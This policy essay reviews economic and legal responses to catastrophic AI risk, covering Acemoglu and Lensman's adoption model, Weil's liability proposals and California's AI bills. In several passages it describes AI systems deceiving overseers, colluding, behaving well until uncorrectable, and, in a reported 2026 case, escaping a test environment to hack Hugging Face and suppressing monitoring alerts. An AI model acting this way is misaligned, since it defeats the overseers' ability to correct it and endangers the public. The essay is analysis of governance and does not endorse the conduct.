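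Acemoglu then addressed the objection that nobody could control a superintelligence, so its own goals would matter a great deal. He imagined that such a system arrives in 2040 and that AI does nothing on its own until then. In 2039 a company, "Corporation X", controls an almost superintelligent AI and could use it to destroy democracy and enslave people. Even if Corporation X only wants to get rich, it might increase inequality until democracy stops working. Safeguards in the model would not help, since the company decides how to use it, and competition with a Corporation Y might make both more ruthless. Acemoglu concluded that people would be unsafe even with perfectly aligned AI, and that they need much stronger institutions to restrain companies and governments. He attributed the fixation on superintelligence partly to hype, which brings the industry talent and investment.

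The story of Corporation X is a good argument that alignment is not enough, but it doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary, because it stops in 2039. If the system that arrives in 2040 has the wrong goals, Corporation X loses control along with everyone else, and that danger could be the larger one even though it comes later. People stay in charge until 2040 only by definition, since Acemoglu sets that date as the arrival of superintelligence or of AI that acts on its own, whichever comes first. The criticism that the argument treats AI as a person doesn't apply to Stuart Russell's version. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with no personality, which dumps dirt because its objective was badly chosen.

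### A model in which waiting pays

Acemoglu had meanwhile given the AI safety community one of its better economic arguments for going slowly. He and Todd Lensman, also at MIT, circulated *Regulating Transformative Technologies* as a working paper in 2023 and published it in 2024, a month after the essay. In it, they ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology, which improves by 2 percent a year, or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, disaster strikes after 20 years on average. From then on the technology does damage worth between one and five times the output of each sector that uses it, and half of those sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once

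gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *S*

The gain is the extra output this year. The probability that the technology is dangerous is *μ*, and the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is dangerous is *λ*. The chance that the sector can't switch back is *η*, and the present value of what it would lose by being stuck is *S*.

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, so the probability falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. Waiting lets society learn about the risk while it can still turn back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, then under their formula no sector switches to it for the first 18 years, and all sectors are using it after a little over 40. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, the first sectors switch after 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. After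 30 years, only 14 percent of sectors have switched to the faster-improving technology, compared with 29 percent for the slower one.

A better technology deserves more caution here because the damage grows with its capabilities. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a stream of damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71 times the first year's damage. If the damage grows by 3.8 percent a year, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500 times the first year's damage. The benefits grow in the same way, but society gets nearly all of them even if it starts using the technology late.

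This result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption. The sums also become infinite if growth exceeds the discount rate, so the model doesn't work for the 10 or 30 percent growth in the extinction models unless the discount rate is even higher.

Private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax equal to the expected damage that a firm leaves to others. If the damage would be four times a sector's output, the firm would bear half of it, and growth is 2.6 percent, the tax starts at 71 percent of the sector's output and falls to 30 percent after 20 years without such damage. A single tax rate for all sectors fails where the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as with disinformation on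 social media. For such cases, they suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

The model shares much with the view that Acemoglu's essay rejects. In both, irreversible harm justifies caution in advance, and companies left to themselves move too fast. Even the 20 percent is based on a figure from the AI safety community. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the roughly 10 percent that experts gave for existential risk in a survey by AI Impacts, the forecasting project, to include lesser misuse as well. But in the model the harm comes from people misusing AI, and it is usually far less severe than extinction. To illustrate irreversibility, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT after finding that it harms learning.

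Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns from the absence of disaster. Nick Bostrom doubted this, arguing that a weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well until nobody can correct it. If society learned nothing from years without a disaster and *μ* stayed at 20 percent, under the formula only 9 percent of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology after 60 years. With Bostrom's assumption, the model therefore implies far more delay than Acemoglu and Lensman calculated. The model leaves out alignment research, though they note that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or something else prevented misuse. Research that made a disaster less likely would have the same effect.

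### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu's opinion of the technology has since changed more than his opinion of the danger. In 2021 he wrote that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. In an August 2026 interview for Fortune, Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he praised AI's mathematical proofs and dismissed people who still call it a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only strings plausible words together. He also feared that liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70 percent of people lost their jobs and their dignity at work.

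That catastrophe would come from AI doing what employers want. It is also hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's own forecasts. Two months earlier, in Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026), he expected companies to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, and productivity to rise by a total of about 0.55 percent over a decade. Huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and he doubted that it was near. Unemployment of 50 percent or more would presumably need it too, so his worst case now depends on much the same technology as the scenarios he wanted people to stop discussing.

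Acemoglu shares some of the AI safety community's goals, including global safety regulation and cooperation between the United States and China to keep the AI race under control. In July 2026 he also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement organised by other economists and Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson, who had organised the 2015 letter on AI and inequality. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the statement had more than 200 initial signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 in total within days.

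The signatories accept that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement, and they don't mention extinction or loss of control. They propose steering AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society". Explaining why he signed, Acemoglu called the pursuit of AGI an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Axios noted that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the statement short and vague. The AI safety community's 2015 open letter had attracted sceptics in much the same way.

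### One challenge in nine

Brynjolfsson has also tried to set the profession's research priorities. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, economic relations between countries, the flow of information, safety risks, well-being and the transition to transformative AI. Its opening lines, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), place "the greatest risks of the coming decade" in the growing gap between AI and the institutions, skills and economic models struggling to keep up with it. That gap could include outdated tax codes as well as machines with the wrong goals.

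The idea of "transformative AI" came from the AI safety community. A November 2024 draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, takes its definition from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defined the term as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. Two of the draft's sixteen questions concern safety and alignment: how to balance the economic benefits of AI against its risks, including existential ones, and what economists can do to help align AI with what society wants.

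Under these two questions, the draft proposes specific work for economists. They could design incentives that make developers pay for the harm their systems do to others, or find ways to combine many people's conflicting preferences into something an AI can learn. They could also extend Jones's calculations to work out when society should continue, slow down or halt development. The draft singles out racing among companies, countries and researchers seeking promotion as a problem, because whoever gets ahead enjoys the benefits while everyone shares the danger.

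So the agenda keeps more of the catastrophic-risk argument than its list of challenges suggests. It names human extinction and includes stopping as an option. But the list dilutes the argument by leaving the challenges unranked. A young economist reading it would not learn that the seventh challenge should come before the third, although the possible loss from the seventh is much larger. The draft also extends the urgency to economic policy as a whole, with a warning that waiting until the technology is ready could be too late.

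The same three economists held a conference at Stanford in September 2025, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists, turned it into a book, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Only one of its sixteen studies is about existential risk, Jones's chapter on how much to spend on reducing it. None is mainly about alignment. The closest, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, is about an economy of AI agents that might collude or get around rules written for people. The rest cover subjects such as innovation, competition, wages, the quality of information and taxation. The NBER's description of the book lists "possible existential risks to humanity" last among its topics.

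The instructions to the contributors help explain the count. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that Brynjolfsson asked contributors to assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists and to work out what follows in their own field. An economist who then models AI as a supply of geniuses for hire has usually assumed that the geniuses do as they are told, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

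The editors also argue, oddly, that Jones's chapter gains credibility from risks described elsewhere in the book, such as monopoly, the concentration of decision-making, and a collapse in the supply of original information as AI makes it less profitable to produce. These could all be serious, but Jones's formula applies to an event that kills everyone, and believing that AI will lead to monopolies gives a reader no new reason to expect such an event.

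Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, one of the three editors, acknowledged the imbalance in a public lecture in December 2025. He divided the economics of AGI into growth, disruption of the labour market, and risks and alignment, and said that he unfortunately had little to say about the last of these. He did argue that people dislike great uncertainty, inequality and rapid change, so an AI aligned with human values would have to take those dislikes into account. He also said that a handful of executives are gambling on everyone's behalf, because they will keep much of the gain if AI goes well, while everyone will bear the losses if it goes badly. Economists have studied this kind of problem for a century, and Korinek could have said much more about it, but he spent most of the lecture on growth and wages. His summary of his research for the NBER lists AI safety as one of eight topics.

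### Attempts to recruit economists

Some people who worry about AI safety have tried to draw economists back to the subject. Charlotte Siegmann, then at MIT, made the most technical attempt in *Economics and AI Risk* (2023). Half of its agenda is about governance and half is about the problem of controlling AI, which she explains to economists from the basics.

One problem Siegmann describes concerns scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters the best expected score for reporting their honest probability. The usual rules work only if the forecast has no effect on what happens. Under a common one, a forecaster who honestly gives an event a 50 percent chance receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome, while one whose 100 percent forecast makes itself come true receives none. An AI trained with such a rule could therefore learn to make the world more predictable instead of predicting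 it well. An economist could work on this without an opinion on the probability of extinction. Siegmann also asks how to keep AI systems from colluding when they supervise one another, and how to keep them from making rash commitments during a conflict. She is less hopeful about contract theory, which she thought had not yet helped to solve the alignment problem.

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a former economist at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, instead asks economists to work out when AI will greatly speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. He values studies of jobs and of how AI spreads through the economy mainly as evidence of the leading AI companies' productive power. He expects economists to object that they have little to contribute, and thinks they are wrong. But his list doesn't include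 alignment either, so economists who took his advice would strengthen the case for urgency while leaving alignment to others.

By 2026 the recruiters had moved somewhat closer to the economists. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with misaligned AI and links to research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute. It then gives similar weight to the concentration of power, misuse and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. The suggested reading on gradual disempowerment includes two of Acemoglu's papers on automation with Pascual Restrepo. The guide therefore treats research on how machines displace workers as research on existential risk, whereas Acemoglu offers it as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence.

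The guide also says that economists may find it hard to publish papers about extinction. They like to study trade-offs, and extinction is what they call a corner solution, an extreme outcome with nothing left to trade off.

One of the best reasons for this shift is that economists have wage records, tax data and well-tested theories of monopoly, so they can learn things about growth, jobs and power that other people could not. But they have no past extinctions to study, and Jones had no data on how well safety spending works, although his results depend heavily on it. Agrawal and colleagues name broad prosperity, the concentration of power, and the redesign of social contracts and public finance as questions that economics is "uniquely positioned to address".

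This division of labour is sensible, provided that others are working on alignment and economists don't present their share of the dangers as the whole. The July statement comes close to presenting it that way. The reason also doesn't explain everything economists have left alone. Races between companies and harms to outsiders are ordinary subjects for them, and directly affect how much developers spend on alignment. Economists can also change direction with the tools they have. In slides for an AI safety seminar in February 2026, Growiec described himself as an economist who used to study long-run growth, "the more, the better", and now studies a technology that could bring enormous growth or human extinction.

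## Gabriel Weil's proposal to make developers pay for uninsurable risk

When a company's activity endangers outsiders, economists usually want to make the company pay for the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, takes seriously the risk that AI kills everyone, and wants American law to treat it the same way. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) looks for a way to give AI companies a financial reason to reduce that risk.

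Weil already knew the AI safety community. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said he had been aware of the argument for over a decade but had considered it a technical problem and worked on climate policy instead. That changed around the time of a 2023 summer fellowship that paired scholars from other fields with AI researchers, where he was the only lawyer. His paper is therefore weak evidence that the argument persuades lawyers in general, but it gave the community a legal tool it had lacked.

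### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as injuring someone in a car accident. State judges make most American tort law case by case, though legislatures can override them.

The usual ground for a suit is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court is unlikely to ask whether a company should have built an AI system at all. The victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make the system safe, there may be no such precaution.

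Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply it to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. For a badly designed product, courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests and runs into the same difficulty as negligence.

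A defendant who loses normally pays compensatory damages, which are meant to leave the victim no worse off than before. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Many people see these as expressing society's disapproval, but the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell gave them a different purpose. If only one victim in ten sues, a company that compensates that victim pays for a tenth of the harm it does, and damages ten times as high would correct its incentives. Weil applies this reasoning to extinction, after which no victims could sue.

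### Why the largest harms cost a company so little

Weil asks listeners to imagine a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If each life is valued at the usual $10 million, eight billion deaths amount to a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The gamble is bad for the world but very good for the company, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

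Catastrophes far smaller than extinction cause the same problem. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid damages for all the deaths. Weil believes liability insurance stops at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, so ordinary damages would not make developers pay for most of the risk.

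A tax could supply one, as it can for carbon dioxide. But every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI models of equal size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can measure that difference well when a model comes out. The danger is easier to judge after a system has failed in a particular way, and the people it harmed can usually tell whom to sue.

### Three changes to the law

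Weil first proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous. Victims would then not have to prove negligence. Developers would also have reason to look for new precautions, because meeting existing industry standards would not protect them from liability.

He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A regulator could set the amount after testing what a model can do. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but would still need an insurer to offer an affordable policy or investors to put up the money instead.

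Neither change covers harms too large for anyone to insure. For those, Weil proposes punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, in which a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. While the company still exists and courts still function, it would have to pay for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, illustrates this with a hypothetical clinical trial of a risky drug. The AI system running the trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average damage of $1 trillion, so the expected damage is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that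 gives each $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

The general rule is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post for effective altruists. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, $2 billion in the example. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation and *C*ₜ is the total for all plaintiffs, so each participant in the trial has a 1 percent share.

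The last ratio depends on whether the same precautions would reduce both the small harm and the large one. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity for all the harms the system might do.

Suppose that deception injured half the participants in the trial and a simple arithmetic error in the doses injured the rest. Making the system more honest might also make a takeover less likely, so the elasticity for deception is 1. Improving its arithmetic would hardly reduce that risk, so the elasticity for dosing errors is 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. Each participant injured by deception would then receive about $33 million in punitive damages, and each participant injured by a wrong dose would receive about $7 million.

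The total is still $2 billion, but it matters which plaintiff gets the money, because juries will be guessing at *N* and companies will work hardest to avoid whatever leads to the largest awards. If dosing errors were as expensive as deception, a company could spend its safety budget on preventing dosing errors instead of deception. The choice of plaintiff would matter little if juries could measure *N* perfectly, because a company could then lower its bill only by lowering the risk of catastrophe.

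### What the scheme needs from alignment researchers

Courts already estimate lost wages and medical costs, but they have no experience estimating *N* or the elasticities, so Weil asks technical researchers for help. For each route to catastrophe, researchers would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that a system is capable of taking it, and another to estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum for *N*, since there may be others that nobody thought of. Researchers could also look for more general signs of danger, such as a tendency to seek power, deceive people or resist being switched off.

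The estimate must be of the risk at the time of training or release, based on what the developer knew or should have known. By the time of the trial, the company has probably withdrawn the system, so the remaining risk may be close to zero. The failure can still be evidence of what the developer should have noticed.

Researchers were already working on tests for dangerous capabilities, but few had reason to ask how much fixing one failure reduces the risk of a much worse one. The question is a good one for alignment research even if courts never use the answer. For example, a company that trains a model to stop lying about drug trials would like to know whether it has made the model honest or only taught it to avoid one kind of lie.

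### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Experts disagree by orders of magnitude about the danger from AI, and the damages are proportional to the estimate the jury accepts. If the jury in the example believed an expert who put the risk at 0.02 percent, the total would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. If it believed one who said 2 percent, the total would rise to $20 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other technical cases. He thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

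He adds that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less information than juries do. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator who believes the risk is between 0.02 and 2 percent can require testing and secure storage without choosing a number, whereas a jury has to choose one. But regulators do have the harder task of deciding which precautions to require.

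The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that would increase damages for each item a failure matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. This would leave less for the jury to decide. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree, and that counting them would track the actual risk only loosely.

### Hiding the warning signs

A company might also get rid of the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe, as Weil admits. How tempting this would be depends partly on how *C*ₜ is measured, which he leaves unclear. He defines it as the *expected* compensable harm, but then suggests measuring it by the harm that the system actually did. The two differ whenever the accident was unlikely.

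Suppose the developer in the example had only a 10 percent chance of causing such a scandal. If *C*ₜ is the actual harm, the participants share $2 billion when the scandal happens, so beforehand the developer expects to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. It can halve that by making scandals half as likely, even if the catastrophe remains just as likely. If *C*ₜ is the expected harm, it is $1 million instead of $10 million, and the punitive damages come to $20 billion. The developer then expects to pay the full $2 billion, and making scandals rarer saves it nothing unless it can eliminate them. This version gives the developer better incentives, but $20 billion is twice what Weil thinks insurers will cover, so the participants might never collect it.

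Neither version works if there are no near misses. Nick Bostrom feared a system that would behave well until nobody could correct it. Weil expects some near misses, from misaligned systems that have narrow goals or that try to take over and fail. He points out that companies need only expect such cases for the threat to work, but concedes that other policies would have to cover dangers that give no warning.

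A developer may also choose not to investigate or document dangers if the records could later help to prove negligence, as Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They mention strict liability as a possible solution, because the developer would then pay regardless of what it knew. Weil's punitive damages partly bring the problem back, because *N* depends on what the developer knew or should have known. An alarming test result in the company's files is therefore likely to increase the award.

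### Should tort law be central or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should mostly fill gaps until the United States has proper regulation, and then support that regulation. They point out that cases take years and usually end in settlements that create no precedent. The threat of damages is also a poor deterrent for overconfident companies, and the company that most underestimates the danger of its model may be the first to release it. Strict liability might also prevent useful work, because developers don't receive all the benefits of what they build.

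Weil replied three months later, also in Lawfare. He argued that a statute could announce the liability before any case arises, that insurers would restrain overconfident developers, and that governments could subsidise useful work directly without letting developers impose risks on others. He also rejected the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. The act requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears the risk of the largest accidents, which is the risk Weil most wants AI developers to bear.

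Their main disagreement is about what regulators can know. Weil argues that rules work well for enforcing established safety practices, but that no established practice makes a highly capable AI system safe. Liability leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to find one. In practice the two sides are closer, because a regulator who decides how much insurance a model needs is also judging how dangerous it is. If no insurer will cover the model, the requirement may amount to a ban. Weil calls the arrangement a bit of a hybrid.

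Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, has since become more critical of relying on liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls it "actively perverse" in some respects, because society depends on AI companies to discover the risks and liability discourages them from looking. He wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure that they look. He also prefers negligence to strict liability, but if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would remove much of the difficulty that led Weil to strict liability, but it would not address harms too large to compensate.

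### Would anyone adopt it?

Weil thinks courts could apply strict liability to AI without departing much from existing law, although they would first have to be persuaded that it is dangerous. He doesn't expect them to change punitive damages. They would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, which they have kept despite Polinsky and Shavell's argument. They are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and in Weil's example punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

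Legislatures could make these changes, but tort reform laws almost always limit liability. Weil hopes that if politicians ever consider banning large training runs, making companies pay for the risks they take will look moderate. He has been discussing the idea with state legislators.

The proposal would also require changing how the law values life. In almost every state, nobody can sue for what a dead person's life was worth to that person. Survivors can sue for their own losses, and the estate can claim for suffering and medical bills before death. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no survivors and no suffering, so the damages for human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would reach that result, but the same rule also sets damages too low for smaller catastrophes.

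Even under a perfect statute, damages would do little to restrain a government that took over the leading AI companies because, as Weil (2024) notes in *The Limits of Liability*, officials care more about political consequences than financial ones.

### California sues OpenAI

The first prominent near miss came in July 2026. OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The evaluation group METR investigated in August and found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

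California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, the Associated Press reported (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive the people monitoring them. It accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing such models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about its safety practices.

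Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports for NPR in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Foreseeability can decide a negligence case, because defendants generally aren't liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. A court could ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen this particular break-in, or only that an AI agent might escape from a test and attack someone. The broader question favours the state. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues published a hypothetical case in which a computer worm written by an AI model escapes from a company's test environment and damages machines around the world. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the suit that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes the danger harder to call unforeseeable.

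But California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, not for negligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's report. Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large. California could also have argued strict liability. Florida did, along with negligence, when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported.

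The nuisance claim covers more than the harm to Hugging Face, since Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments", which is very close to Weil's starting point. But the state seeks different remedies from Weil's. It wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, take the profits from the risky ones and impose civil penalties. Those profits may have little to do with how much worse the attack could have been. The judge would also have to decide which safety practices to order, a decision Weil wanted to leave to the companies.

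The complaint also gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own announcement in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The suit also accuses the company of a lack of transparency, so withholding information is also a legal risk. Still, a rival's lawyers might well advise it to publish less.

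The break-in supports Weil on one point, because systems capable of serious harm revealed a misaligned goal before any catastrophe, and there was a victim who could sue.

### What Weil keeps

Weil keeps misalignment as a cause of catastrophe, and his central example is a misaligned system that deceives its overseers. But *N* also includes misuse, such as terrorists building a bioweapon with an AI system's help. Extinction is still part of the calculation and would dominate it unless its probability were tiny, but harm becomes uninsurable far below that level, at about 1,000 deaths under present insurance limits. Weil treats irreversibility as a legal problem, because nobody can compensate the victims afterwards. He is more hopeful than Bostrom, because his scheme depends on smaller accidents happening first.

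Under Weil's proposal, a company could reduce what it expects to pay by doing technical alignment work, waiting for better tools, or deciding not to build the system. Because one company's alignment research also helps its competitors, liability alone would lead to too little such research. Weil would therefore add subsidies and put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

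## How statutes define catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil wants a jury to estimate, after an accident, how much worse it could have been, but legislators have to define in advance which dangers count, precisely enough for a company to know whether it is breaking the law. California, New York and the European Union have written such definitions since 2024. None of them contains the word "extinction", although some people who campaigned for these laws were worried about it.

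### SB 1047, California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, usually by helping to draft it and lobbying for it. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had organised a 2023 public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

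Legislators heard the original argument, including its warning of human extinction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warn of dangers ranging from inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

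The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm". A model could cause it by helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, or through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale also counted if the model caused it while acting with limited human oversight and doing something that would be a crime for a person, such as one requiring intent or gross negligence. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

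Loss of control was not a separate category, though a rogue model that killed people would probably have fallen under the clause on autonomous crime. The reporting rules would have covered it more directly, by requiring developers to report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or when its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) escaped, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

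SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million, and to some modified versions of them. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to shut everything down promptly, including the training run. The shutdown rule resembled what alignment researchers call corrigibility, but it covered the company's ability to switch a model off, not whether the model would resist.

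The developer would have been barred from releasing the model, or using it internally, if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

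All this depended on "reasonable care", a standard that Weil thinks works badly when nobody knows how to make a system safe. A court could also have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, so a company as careless as the rest of the industry would have had some defence. Still, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have given companies a commercial reason to find out how to make models safer. The laws that California and New York later passed contain no similar ban.

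### The veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Some opponents worried about the bill's effect on start-ups and freely available models, or thought that Congress should act instead. Others thought it addressed the wrong dangers. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener replied that governments tend to wait for technology to do harm and then lament it, and that he wanted to act first.

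Lofgren's criticism applies more to the sponsors' motives than to the bill's text. The bill covered attacks on power grids and terrorism with biological weapons, which governments already plan for and which people can take seriously without believing in superintelligence. In 2024 there was little evidence that AI models could cause such attacks. There is more now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, although that incident caused far less damage than the bill's definition requires.

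Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

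Despite his objection about size, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill exactly a year later, and it has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and critic of SB 1047. SB 53 was meant to put the group's report into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind one of SB 1047's sponsors, called it the "weaker sequel" in its newsletter *AISN #63*. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

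The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is weaker than SB 1047 but defines catastrophic risk more clearly. The bill describes it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The bill therefore names loss of control explicitly, whereas SB 1047 covered it only by implication.

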